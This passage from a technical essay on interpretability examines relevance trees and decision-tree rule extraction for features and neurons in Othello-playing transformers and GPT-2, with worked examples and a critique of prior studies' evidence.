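For the union feature, the author displayed the two highest-scoring upstream features of each sign. The positive ones were the column and row features, with roughly equal scores, and the negative ones were the two occupancy features. This is close to the made-up example of P, Q and O in the earlier sections. One level further back, three upstream features supplied the evidence for the column pattern. (The text gives the row feature's label at this point, but the pattern and the accompanying figure belong to the column feature.)

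The scores and average boards are observations, but the claim that the column and row features are alternatives is an inference, since weight relevance omits the bias and so can't distinguish "or" from "and". The inference is reasonable because the union feature seemed to be active on boards where A1 was legal in general, and a feature that needed both lines would be active on only a few of them. The author also collected co-activation statistics, but the post gives no error rate for the union feature, so it is unclear how often it is active when A1 is illegal or inactive when A1 is legal.

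The author points out that Othello has a limited number of circuits to find, which should make it possible to check whether an explanation is complete. A rough check is easy for A1. Lines run from the corner in three directions, and on a 6×6 board each can enclose one to four opposing discs, so 12 patterns make A1 legal. The two positive branches match two of them. The diagonal through B2 and C3 is missing, as are all the longer lines. Features below the cut-off may cover these patterns, or the column and row features may also respond to longer lines, which an average board would not show clearly. Grouping the boards where A1 is legal by pattern would show which features are active for each pattern.

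Another doubt is that the union feature's "or" may come from the transcoder, even if the direction the feature reads is real. The transcoder imitates a LayerNorm, which only centres and rescales the stream, so the model has no threshold at that point to match the one that makes the feature active or inactive. The column and row features both add their vectors to the stream. If those vectors partly point the same way, the stream contains a running total of the evidence for A1, and the next MLP is the first place where the model could turn that total into something like a yes or no. The column pattern is less doubtful because it appears at an MLP, where the model itself can combine facts non-linearly.

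The post also reports much higher absolute relevance for the inhibitory features than for the union feature. The author suggests that relevance might therefore measure how specialised a feature's computation is, since the inhibitory feature reads one direction (legality) and the union feature reads several. Geometry explains much of this. Because the score is a cosine similarity, the squares of a feature's scores with perpendicular upstream vectors can't sum to more than 1. If $k$ such vectors contribute equally, each score is at most

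$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

or 0.71 for two inputs and 0.29 for twelve. A low score may therefore just mean that a feature has many inputs. A path that always takes the largest score will favour features that pass on a single direction over features that combine evidence, although the combining is the more interesting part of the computation.

### A feature that lowers the score of a legal move

When the author traced trees for other moves, similar inhibitory features kept appearing. They had three properties in common:

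- The feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below −0.95 with the move's unembedding vector, so it pointed almost directly against the move.
- When the feature was active, the move was legal more than half the time.
- The feature was never active when the model was predicting the final move of the game.

The author suggests that these features even out the probabilities of the legal moves. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The amount of suppression might depend on a count of the legal moves, but the author thinks it more likely depends on what the model has learned about each stage of the game. When the model predicts the final move, only one square is left, so there is nothing to even out.

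This could work, but only if the suppression is uneven. Suppose A1 and F2 are the only legal moves, with logits of 6 and 4, and the illegal moves have negligible probability. The softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, gives A1 a probability of

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{4}} \approx 0.88 .$$

Subtracting 2 from the logits of both A1 and F2 leaves their probabilities unchanged, while subtracting 3 from A1's logit and 1 from F2's gives each move a probability of 0.5. The inhibitory feature for A1 should therefore be most active when A1's logit would otherwise be too high relative to those of the other legal moves, perhaps because A1 is legal along several lines at once.

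Another possible explanation is that the feature lowers the logit as a hedge against mistakes, because the model's estimate of the board is uncertain. A feature that meets the second criterion could still be active on many boards where A1 is illegal. Its inactivity when the model predicts the final move also fits this explanation, since finding the last empty square doesn't require the colour of any disc.

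Comparing the probabilities of all legal moves before and after setting the feature to zero would test these explanations better than checking only whether A1 becomes more likely. Removing a feature that writes almost directly against A1 will raise A1's probability whatever the feature's purpose. If the feature evens out probabilities, they should become more unequal without it. If it is a hedge, the main effect of removing it should be that the model predicts A1 more often when A1 is illegal, and the feature should be most active where the model's representation of the board is least accurate. Comparing boards at the same stage of the game but with different numbers of legal moves would also show whether the suppression depends on the number of legal moves or on the stage.

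### The larger model as a bag of heuristics

The original eight-layer OthelloGPT has similar detectors among its ordinary neurons. In a 2024 project, researchers counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal on the 8×8 board, between 15 and 18 for each square. They treated every MLP neuron as a classifier and found 610 that detected a union of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. (F1 is 1 only if a classifier has no false alarms and no misses.) Neurons dedicated to a single move in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of the patterns at this standard. Union detectors therefore also occur outside the small model and its dictionaries. The F1 scores in the larger model are much stronger evidence for them than an average board is.

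When the researchers removed these neurons from the middle and later layers before the last, the probability of the neuron's move fell by 1.5% on average and other moves were hardly affected. Removing them from the last layer raised the probability of the neuron's move by 15% on average. The output weights of these last-layer neurons pointed strongly against the move, with scores almost always below −0.8. The neurons closely resemble the inhibitory feature in the small model, which makes that feature less likely to be an artefact of its transcoder. The researchers made the same guess, that the suppression helps to produce equal probabilities, but their experiment measured only how strongly the neurons suppress moves. They also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which suppression by stage of the game would require.

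They concluded more broadly that OthelloGPT probably adds up many local rules that are often right, rather than using a single compact procedure to update the board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the project, describes one such rule. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 aren't blank, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and the model then takes more layers to get those squares right.

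The architecture gives some reason to expect rules like this. A person would update the board after each move by adding the new disc and flipping the enclosed ones. A transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this, because it finishes computing a board only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next position can't use that result. The small model has three layers for games of about 32 moves, so it has to work on many moves in parallel, using partial information about each.

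The A1 tree fits this picture because it consists of patterns for one particular square, with evidence on both sides. The researchers had worried that the larger model might have learned so many separate rules only because it had room for them, and that a smaller model might have to find a more general method. The small model's column and row features suggest it also relies on rules for particular squares. However, a relevance tree divides any computation into pieces and shows only the largest, so it would probably look like a set of local rules even if the model also had a more general method. The 2024 researchers couldn't rule out such a method either.

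The two models also seem to handle occupancy in a similar way. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, another note from the project, the token embedding records which square was just played, and some first-layer attention heads carry that information to later positions. One step is enough because an occupied square never becomes empty again. In the small model, one of the two occupancy features is in a first-layer attention head, which fits this account.

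### How the model keeps track of colours

Colour is harder to trace than occupancy. The token for A2 is the same whichever player made the move, so whether the disc is "mine" or "theirs" depends on how many moves ago it was placed and whether it has flipped since. The weight relevance omits attention patterns, and the diagram omits position embeddings for readability. The tree can therefore show that earlier moves support "A2 theirs", but not how the model computes whose disc it is.

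A bachelor's thesis project on the eight-layer model offers a partial answer. The project found that most of the model's attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves. "Mine" heads attend to moves an even number of steps back, and "yours" heads to those an odd number back. Their attention patterns hardly vary from game to game (average variance 0.0007 over 200 games), and the heads usually give less weight to older moves.

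The thesis proposes that these heads copy each square's colour from the representations of the board at earlier moves, and reverse it where the change of player requires. Moves at which the square flipped give the strongest signal, so the result is a weighted average that favours the square's colour after its last flip. In one example, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at one move and corrected it at the next, apparently using a flip three moves earlier.

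The thesis tested this by keeping only the parts of the stream that represented "mine", "yours", "flipped" and the stream's average, then running each attention layer on what was left. Over 64,000 games, the colours that a probe read from the output matched those from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, or 76.8% with only the flipped directions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the proposed circuit captures a good part of what the heads do. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, square and stage of the game. The thesis calls the circuit a rough approximation.

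If attention patterns in the small model are equally stable, its relevance scores could include them with little extra computation. Multiplying each attention score by the head's average attention to moves one step back, two steps back and so on would distinguish the player's own moves from the opponent's without tracing every game separately.

In the second half of the thesis, the author warns against trusting convincing examples. After the heads copy the old colours, the MLPs need to flip the newly enclosed discs. The author found neurons whose weights matched particular flips, such as one for a diagonal line of discs ending at C2. In two randomly chosen cases, a single neuron with the expected weights seemed to produce the flip, and one of these held up when tested. The author then assigned neurons to flipping rules throughout the model and, for each move, replaced the activations of all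 the other neurons with their averages. If the theory were right, the neurons left intact should still have flipped the correct discs.

They did no better than when all the neurons were averaged, except in later layers, where few neurons were replaced because so many matched some rule. The author sees this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons implement interpretable rules, but notes that the experiment covered only one type of rule and may have had a bug. Like this theory before the large experiment, the A1 account has readable weights and a few persuasive cases.

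### What a test of the A1 account would involve

The forum post suggests changing features and rerunning the model as future work. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a similar model, with the same board size and stream width but six layers. In one experiment, the opponent had a disc on a square that two legal moves depended on. Zhang zeroed nine transcoder features in the fifth layer that responded to the state of that square.

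The intervention raised the probability of a move that would be legal only if the disc weren't the opponent's from 0.02% to 7.37%. Removing an unrelated feature left that probability at 0.02%. The total probability of the two moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%, so the model still mostly behaved as if the disc were there. The same intervention one or two layers earlier had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that later layers recovered the information or that other features compensated for its loss. All six of the thesis's interventions come from a single game, so they are also case studies.

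An obvious first test for A1 would use a board where A1 is occupied but A2 and A3 match the column pattern. If the two occupancy features keep the union feature inactive, setting both to zero should activate it and make the model more likely to predict A1. Setting only one to zero might have no effect, since the other carries the same information.

Removing the column feature should weaken the union feature on boards where A1 is legal only along the column, but not on boards where it is legal only along the row. If the effect is the same on both, the row and column features aren't separate detectors. A third set of boards, where A1 is legal only along the diagonal, would show whether the union feature also responds to that direction.

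Even if every prediction held, the explanation would cover only one of the model's 32 possible moves. Extending it to the others may be difficult. In Zhang's model, fewer than 2% of last-layer transcoder features matched simple rules about the game almost perfectly, and Zhang thinks it is impossible for now to trace that model completely. The small model's last layer may be easier to interpret, but the post examines only a few of its features, found by following the highest scores.

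## Decision trees fitted to recorded activations

The relevance tree for A1 couldn't show whether the union feature needs one line of discs or both, because weight relevance omits the bias. Recorded activations can help settle this. Researchers run the model on many positions, record when a neuron or feature is active and what else is true at the time, and use an algorithm to learn a sequence of yes/no tests that predicts the activity.

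### How an algorithm learns a tree

The standard algorithm starts with all positions in one group. It tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates active positions from inactive ones, and repeats this within each of the two new groups. Each group that it stops splitting becomes a leaf, and the tree makes the same prediction for every position in that leaf.

A common measure of separation is Gini impurity. If the target is active in a share $p$ of a group's positions, the group's impurity is

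$$G = 2p(1-p).$$

Impurity is the chance that two random positions from the group differ in whether the target is active. It is 0 if the target is active in all or none of the group's positions, and 0.5 if it is active in half. The best test is the one that most reduces the average impurity, with each new group weighted by its size.

In the running example, P and Q represent lines that A1 would flank, O represents "A1 is occupied", and $f$ represents "A1 is legal". Suppose 100 recorded positions look like this:

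| Active upstream features | Positions | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| O alone | 20 | inactive |
| O and P | 10 | inactive |
| O and Q | 10 | inactive |
| P alone | 15 | active |
| Q alone | 10 | active |
| P and Q | 5 | active |
| None | 30 | inactive |

Since $f$ is active in 30 positions, the impurity starts at $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Testing O produces a group of 40 with an impurity of 0 and a group of 60 with an impurity of 0.5. Their weighted average is 0.30, a fall of 0.120. Testing P instead gives a fall of 0.115, and testing Q gives 0.060, so the algorithm chooses O. Among the 60 positions where O is inactive, P reduces the impurity by 0.25 and Q by 0.17, so P comes next. Q then separates the remaining 40 positions perfectly:

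```
Is O active?
  yes: f is inactive (40 positions)
  no:  Is P active?
         yes: f is active (20 positions)
         no:  Is Q active?
                yes: f is active (10 positions)
                no:  f is inactive (30 positions)
```

Each path to an active leaf is a list of conditions joined by AND, and joining the paths with OR gives a rule for the whole feature. Here the rule is "(P and not O) or (Q and not P and not O)", which simplifies to "(P or Q) and not O". Either P or Q is therefore enough when O is inactive, which the weight relevances couldn't show. The tree tests O first because it is fitted to the positions where $f$ is inactive as well as those where it is active. The co-activation score ERA, which doesn't use the inactive positions, gave O almost no weight. N, which has a high weight relevance but is never active, doesn't appear in the tree because testing it doesn't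 divide the positions.

However, a tree that correctly predicts whether $f$ is active at every recorded position can still be wrong at other positions. None of the 100 recorded positions has P, Q and O active together. If all three had an activation of 2, then with the weights from the earlier example and a bias of −0.5, the pre-activation would be $1 + 1 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. So $f$ would be active, but the tree predicts that it is inactive.

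A tree can also omit a real cause. If the bias were −1.5, $f$ would be active only in the five positions with both P and Q. The algorithm would test Q, then P, and stop, because those two tests already classify all 100 positions correctly. The tree would omit O, even though O would still inhibit $f$ if all three were active.

Trees can predict how active a feature is as well as whether it is active. Each split in a regression tree uses the test that most reduces the variance of the activations, and each leaf predicts the average activation of its training examples. *Decision Trees*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, describes the result as a piecewise constant approximation, which means that the predictions rise in steps even if the activation rises smoothly.

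### Keeping the tree small

Without a limit, the algorithm can keep splitting until the tree fits noise in the data. One remedy is to limit the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, and a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024. Another remedy is to require a minimum number of examples in each leaf.

Cost-complexity pruning grows a large tree first and then removes tests that don't improve it enough. It looks for the subtree $T$ with the lowest value of

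$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of examples that the tree misclassifies, $|T|$ is the number of leaves, and $\alpha$ is the penalty per leaf. The example tree makes no errors and has four leaves, so it costs $4\alpha$. Removing the test on Q leaves three leaves and 10 errors, at a cost of $0.10 + 3\alpha$. A single leaf that always predicts "inactive" makes 30 errors and costs $0.30 + \alpha$. The full tree is cheapest for any $\alpha$ below 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an extra test that corrected only one position in 100 wouldn't survive, because it would save 0.01 and cost 0.05.

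OpenML, a site that catalogues machine-learning experiments, lists scikit-learn's default pruning penalty as zero, so the library doesn't prune a tree unless the researcher sets a penalty. The Othello studies described below mainly control tree size by limiting depth.

### Earlier work on rule extraction

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes pedagogical from decompositional methods. Pedagogical methods fit a tree to the network's predictions without using its internals, while decompositional methods fit a simple model to each unit that predicts the unit's activation from its inputs.

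One decompositional method, CRED, handles networks with a single hidden layer. It fits a decision tree that predicts the output from the hidden units, using tests such as "hidden unit 2 is above 0.5". For each test, it fits another tree that predicts the result from the network's inputs. It then replaces the tests on hidden units with the rules that predict them. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends the method to several hidden layers by working backwards one layer at a time. This backward process is much like growing a relevance tree, except that recorded activations determine the branches.

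Fitting trees layer by layer through the hidden units can reveal a rule that a tree on the raw inputs would miss. Suppose a unit is active when exactly one of A and B is active, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on A alone leaves the unit active in half the cases in each group, and so does splitting on B. Neither split reduces the impurity, so the algorithm ranks A and B no higher than irrelevant inputs. But if a hidden unit already represents "A but not B", a test on that unit identifies half of the active cases. Zilke and colleagues built a network for an eight-input version of this problem, and DeepRED extracted its rules. A tree that tests raw moves in Othello has a similar difficulty with disc colour, because "mine" and "theirs" swap after every move.

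The drawback is that merging the rules multiplies them. Suppose a rule has three tests, and each test expands into four alternative rules with three tests of their own. One substitution produces $4^3 = 64$ rules with up to nine tests each. A second produces up to $64 \times 4^9$, or about 17 million, before any simplification. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the running time of DeepRED and a successor as exponential for this reason. The networks in the DeepRED experiments had at most 70 hidden units. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) avoids merging by fitting a small, separate tree to each layer.

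Tests on single inputs also describe sums awkwardly. Suppose a unit is active when at least five of ten equally weighted inputs are active. An OR of ANDs needs 252 clauses to express this rule, one for every set of five inputs. An oblique tree needs only one test, because its tests compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, added a penalty that sets most of the weights in each test to zero. They trained a tree to replace the last layers of VGG16, an image classifier, on 16 image classes. The tree had 39 nodes and a test error of 7.90%, compared with the network's 6.79%. But its 19 tests used 1,366 of the 8,192 available neurons, or at least about 72 neurons per test on average. A sparser tree used 408 neurons and had an error of 9.56%. The trees were useful for controlling the network, since zeroing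 neurons according to a tree's weights usually changed the predicted class as planned. They are harder to use as explanations because, although they need fewer tests than trees with simple tests, each test is hard to read.

### Trees for OthelloGPT's neurons

The 2024 project that described OthelloGPT as a bag of heuristics compared neurons with patterns researchers had listed in advance. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to find the patterns instead. They studied the MLP neurons of the original eight-layer model, which plays on the 8×8 board. The trees' inputs were 320 yes/no facts: whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the last move, and whether the last move flipped it. They used 6,000 games and limited the trees to a depth of 4, with at least 50 examples per leaf.

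The regression trees were scored by $R^2$, the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the tree explains. In layer 5 (counting from zero), 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an $R^2$ above 0.7. A tree that meets this threshold can still leave almost 30% of the variance unexplained.

The depth limit may cause the method to miss some neurons with simple rules. The shortest patterns that make a move legal involve three squares, so four tests are enough for any one of them. But a rule satisfied by either of two such patterns that share the empty square involves five squares. On some boards the tree has to check all five, so a tree of depth 4 can only approximate the rule. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for a single rule with five conditions.

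The trees did better than two simpler methods. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few board facts, and RIPPER learns a list of rules for when the neuron is active. The model's neurons apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, while lasso has only the sum. A sum with a threshold can easily describe a neuron that is active when two facts are both true, but a sum alone will do badly. The comparison with lasso therefore shows that the threshold matters, but not that the neuron carries out a sequence of yes/no tests.

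The trees' agreement with the neurons' input weights is a better sign that the trees found the right inputs. Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with the directions that linear probes had found for the board facts, and listed the facts whose directions aligned unusually strongly with the weights. The trees' most important facts overlapped with these lists more than the other methods' most important facts did. Trees performed about as well when their inputs were the probes' readings of the model's activations instead of the true board.

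To check whether the neurons might be using another copy of the board, they also removed the probe directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three options. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, though not a nonlinear one.

### Replacing and removing the neurons

Singh and colleagues tested whether the trees' predictions could replace the neurons themselves. They substituted predictions for every neuron whose tree had an $R^2$ above 0.7, in progressively more layers. They left out the last layer, which seems to make final corrections that simple rules don't explain. The model's legal-move accuracy remained high and its output probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average values, performance fell sharply, especially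 in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute to the model's output. The test doesn't cover the neurons that the trees predict poorly, since those stayed in place.

A more specific test used the rules to choose which neurons to set to zero. For each of the 60 squares on which a player can move, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that make the move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. A program then searched the rules to find neurons that respond to the target pattern. (Regression trees predict a number, so the program first divided their leaves into "on" and "off" at the threshold that gave the least variation within each group.) Using 500 new games, the researchers set these neurons to zero in positions where only the target pattern was present, and again in positions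 where only the control was present.

If the rules are right, the move should lose much more probability in the target positions. The model gives every legal move roughly the same probability, so with ten legal moves each starts at about 0.10.

| Effect on the move's probability, 48 squares | Target positions | Control positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
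| Fell below 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On the strictest measure, the effect was about ten times as common in the target positions. The table leaves out the 12 squares around the centre, which Singh and colleagues excluded after finding weaker results there. With all 60 squares included, the same measure gives 5.8% against 1.5%, a ratio of about four.

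These ratios are good evidence that the rules identify neurons involved in particular patterns. But in almost two-thirds of the target positions, even without the central squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. The researchers acknowledge that the model must have other ways to recognise the same pattern. The average fall in the control positions was also half as large as in the target positions. One likely reason is that many neurons detect unions of patterns, so a neuron that responds to a diagonal for H3 may also respond to a row for H3, and removing it weakens both.

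A rule for when a neuron is active also doesn't explain what effect the neuron has. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose activity best matched "G2 was flipped". Two of them wrote "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, as one might expect, and the other two had different functions related to G2. The neurons' output weights show this difference, which is missing from their decision trees.

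### Trees for sparse features

Zhang applied the method to transcoder and SAE features in the six-layer model of the 6×6 game. The trees could split on about 700 yes/no descriptions of the position, which covered the contents of each square, recent moves, the direction of flips, the stage of the game and the number of legal moves. For each feature, Zhang considered trees up to a depth of 10 and chose the shallowest with an F1 score of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the best-scoring tree if none did that well.

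| Layer | Transcoder features ever active | Transcoder features analysed | Of these, F1 above 0.99 | Of these, F1 above 0.90 | SAE features with F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 543 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 820 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 1,075 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 1,422 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 896 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 3,151 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

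Some of the rules are simple. One transcoder feature in layer 0 is active until a player moves on either of two particular opening squares. A feature in layer 1 is active near the end of the game, when the board has at least 28 pieces and fewer than three legal moves. The rule for this second feature makes obvious sense, but its F1 score is 0.959, below the 0.99 standard.

The share of features with nearly perfect rules falls steadily with depth. Zhang takes this to mean that early layers represent local facts and later layers represent complicated combinations. But at the lower F1 threshold of 0.90, the transcoder scores fall until layer 3 and then rise. Zhang attributes most of the last layer's moderate scores to deep trees that a person couldn't really understand. That is plausible, but it means that F1 alone doesn't measure how understandable a feature is, because the number of tests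 also matters.

The 58.1% for layer 0 is also a percentage of only the 258 features analysed, out of 543 that are ever active there. Zhang excluded features with fewer than three active or fewer than three inactive examples. The 150 features with nearly perfect rules are 28% of the 543.

### Why the F1 scores are hard to interpret

F1 depends on how common the active examples are. In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives, it is

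$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive examples before fitting the trees, and describes no separate validation set with the natural proportions. The validation scores therefore seem to come from balanced data. Suppose a tree detects 99% of a feature's active positions and gives false alarms on 1% of the inactive ones. With 100 positions of each kind, it has 99 true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 score is 0.99. But if the feature is active in only 100 of 10,000 positions, the same tree has 99 false positives and an F1 score of

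$$\frac{198}{198 + 99 + 1} \approx 0.66.$$

Sparse features are rarely active. In layer 0, an average of 13.6 of the 543 transcoder features (2.5%) are active at once, and at that frequency the same tree would score 0.83. A score of 0.90 on balanced data is also less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "active" would score 0.67. These problems don't affect a rule that is exactly right, as some of the layer 0 rules may be, but they do mean that a nearly perfect score on balanced data doesn't guarantee a nearly perfect description of the feature in real games.

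Small samples add to the uncertainty. Zhang reports a tree with an F1 score of 1.000 for a layer 4 feature with only 30 active examples. With some 700 descriptions to choose from, a tree might find one that fits so few cases by chance. The reported scores are also slightly inflated because they are the same validation scores used to choose the tree depth.

Zhang contrasts the F1 scores above 0.99 with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for the neurons in the earlier study, and suggests that sparse features remove a limit that polysemantic neurons put on the fit. But the two measures aren't comparable. In the 100-position example, the tree predicts perfectly whether $f$ is active, so its F1 score is 1. But with a bias of −0.5, $f$'s activation is 0.5 when only one of P and Q is active and 1.5 when both are. If each of the four leaves predicts its average activation, the leaf for P combines 15 positions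 at 0.5 with five at 1.5, and the tree's $R^2$ is only 0.72, barely above Singh and colleagues' cut-off. The studies also differ in board size, model, maximum depth and available descriptions.

### Whether the trees or their inputs are to blame

A tree may fail to predict a feature because the feature depends on a more complicated combination of the available facts, or because the right fact is missing. Zhang tried to tell these cases apart with random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Each forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10 and used the same descriptions as the single trees. If only the forest can predict a feature, the feature presumably needs a more complicated rule. A fact may be missing if the forest fails too.

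| Which method has an F1 score above 0.90 | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes that the main problem is the choice of descriptions. The SAE results support this, since both methods fail more than twice as often as the forest helps, but for transcoder features the two outcomes are equally common. A forest can also fail when every relevant fact is available. For example, trees that test one fact at a time may badly approximate a feature that is active when a weighted sum of many facts exceeds a threshold. The "both" row doesn't show that most features have readable rules, because its standard is 0.90 and the single tree can have ten levels.

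### Interventions guided by the trees

Zhang also tested whether the features do what their rules suggest. Two transcoder features in layer 0 had perfect rules, "the current move is 32" and "the current move is 18", where the numbers refer to squares. In a position where the current move was 32, Zhang swapped the two features' activations. If later layers use these features to identify the move, the model should then predict moves as if the current move were 18.

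The total probability of the two moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that would have been legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. This happened even though the original token embedding was still in the residual stream, so the later layers apparently relied on what the first MLP wrote about the move.

The nine layer 4 features in the last section's experiment on an opponent's disc also came from the trees. Removing all nine lowered the probability of the moves that depended on the disc from 25.7% to 21.8%, but when Zhang removed only three of them, it fell further, to 17.5%. Some of the other six must therefore have had the opposite effect, at least in combination, although all nine had rules about the same square.

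Another case shows even more clearly that knowing when a feature is active isn't enough to predict its effect. A rule with eight levels of tests about the board, flips and past moves predicted a layer 1 feature's activity with an F1 score of 0.991. Removing the feature early in the game raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%, so it was making the model worse on that input. As with the neurons for G2, finding the feature's effect requires looking downstream.

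### Using upstream features as the inputs

Both Othello studies used facts about the board as inputs to their trees. Such a tree can show that a neuron responds to A1 being empty, but not which earlier units supplied that information. A tree can explain the neuron in terms of the model's own parts if its inputs are the recorded activations of upstream features, as in the 100-position example.

There may be thousands of upstream features, including many that correlate with the target without affecting it. Relevance scores can narrow them down. Suppose C is a feature that is active in exactly the same positions as O, but its decoder vector is perpendicular to $f$'s encoder vector:

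| Feature | Weight relevance | Fall in impurity at the first test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.115 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| O | −0.5 | 0.120 |
| N | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.120 |

The recorded activations can't distinguish C from O, but considering only features with a large positive or negative weight relevance would exclude C. A tree fitted to the remaining features would then ignore N, which the weights can't distinguish from P. This would leave the three features that affect $f$ in these positions.

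One can also use the weights to check the finished tree. If the upstream features affect $f$ by addition alone, $f$ is active whenever their contributions, the error and the bias add up to more than its threshold. This exact rule is a single oblique test with the weight relevances as its weights, so it doesn't have to be learned from data. The tree is a readable summary of the rule for the positions that actually occur. One can use the exact rule to find where the summary would be wrong for combinations the data don't contain, such as P, Q and O together. This check doesn't work for board facts, because no equally simple formula connects them to $f$, or for ordinary SAE features on either side of an MLP, because the path runs through the neurons.

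However, the tree can't use a feature that was excluded by its score. A hundred weak inputs might together decide whether $f$ is active without any of them becoming a candidate. The candidates also need labels. Anyone can check that "A1 is empty", but "feature 145 is active" means little until someone has worked out what feature 145 represents. Tracing the evidence further back requires a tree for each test, and combining those trees multiplies the rules, as in DeepRED.

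### Rules from upstream features in GPT-2

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) come closest to this combination in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used weights to choose upstream SAE features and joined them into rules for features at the output of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, but they didn't fit trees. Their basic rule is a skip-gram, in which one feature is active at an earlier token and another at the current token. For instance, one first-layer feature is active on "then" if "If" appeared earlier.

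Each rule needs a key feature $k$, which the head attends to, and a query feature $q$ at the current token. With 24,576 upstream features, there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues chose the 100 key features with the highest value of $f_e \cdot k_d W_V$, which is the fixed part of a contribution through an attention head. For each key feature, they chose the 100 query features that most increase the attention it receives. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient that measures how much each pair affects $f$ on a small set of training examples.

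The final description joins the highest-ranked pairs with OR. It predicts that $f$ is active at position $t$ if

$$\bigvee_{(q,k)} \Bigl[\,a_q(t) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; a_k(s) > 0 \text{ for some } s \le t\,\Bigr].$$

For most features, about 100 such rules gave a good description, though the results were worse in later layers. Ranking by gradient detected more of the active cases with fewer rules but gave more false alarms. A list of 100 rules is long for a single feature, even if each rule is easy to read.

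The test was also lenient. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues used equal numbers of the examples that activated it most and random examples that didn't activate it. They point out that random examples rarely resemble the active ones, so an overly broad rule may produce few false alarms. A fair test of the "If … then" rule would include sentences that contain both words but don't activate the feature.

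The presence of one token can cancel the effect of another. One first-layer feature is normally active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and found signs of one in more than a quarter of first-layer features. To check the effect, they added one to four copies of the suppressing token to the start of examples that matched a feature's skip-gram. On average, the feature's activation fell as they added more copies. They also found features that depend on how often a word appears, which no rule about a single earlier token can express.

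The value score for "twitter" is −0.007, against 0.119 for "://", so it hardly pushes the feature down directly. Its attention score is 0.097, against 0.079 for "://", so it suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". A relevance filter that kept only the largest positive and negative value scores would probably discard "twitter", and a tree fitted to the remaining features couldn't include the exception. For attention features, the candidates therefore need to include features that compete for attention, as well as those that write strongly towards or against the target.

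## Neurons or learned features as the nodes

A relevance tree can use neurons as nodes instead of learned features. An upstream neuron's output weights can replace the decoder vector in both the weight relevance and the contribution, so this version doesn't require training an SAE or a transcoder.

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder anyway because a single neuron can have several meanings. A chain of five neurons with two meanings each has $2^5 = 32$ possible readings. A tree built for one input is less ambiguous than a tree built from weights alone, because the input text often shows which meaning applies.

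Learned features also have drawbacks. Tracing stops at their reconstruction errors, and someone has to train a dictionary for every layer and retrain them if the model changes. The tree also depends on the dictionary, as with the two different graphs for the Copenhagen prompt.

### Why neuron circuits looked so large

Earlier results seemed to justify using features despite these drawbacks. In Marks and colleagues' tests of subject–verb agreement, circuits of features were far smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons mistakenly treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second matrix, as neurons. The actual neurons are the activations between the MLP's two matrices.

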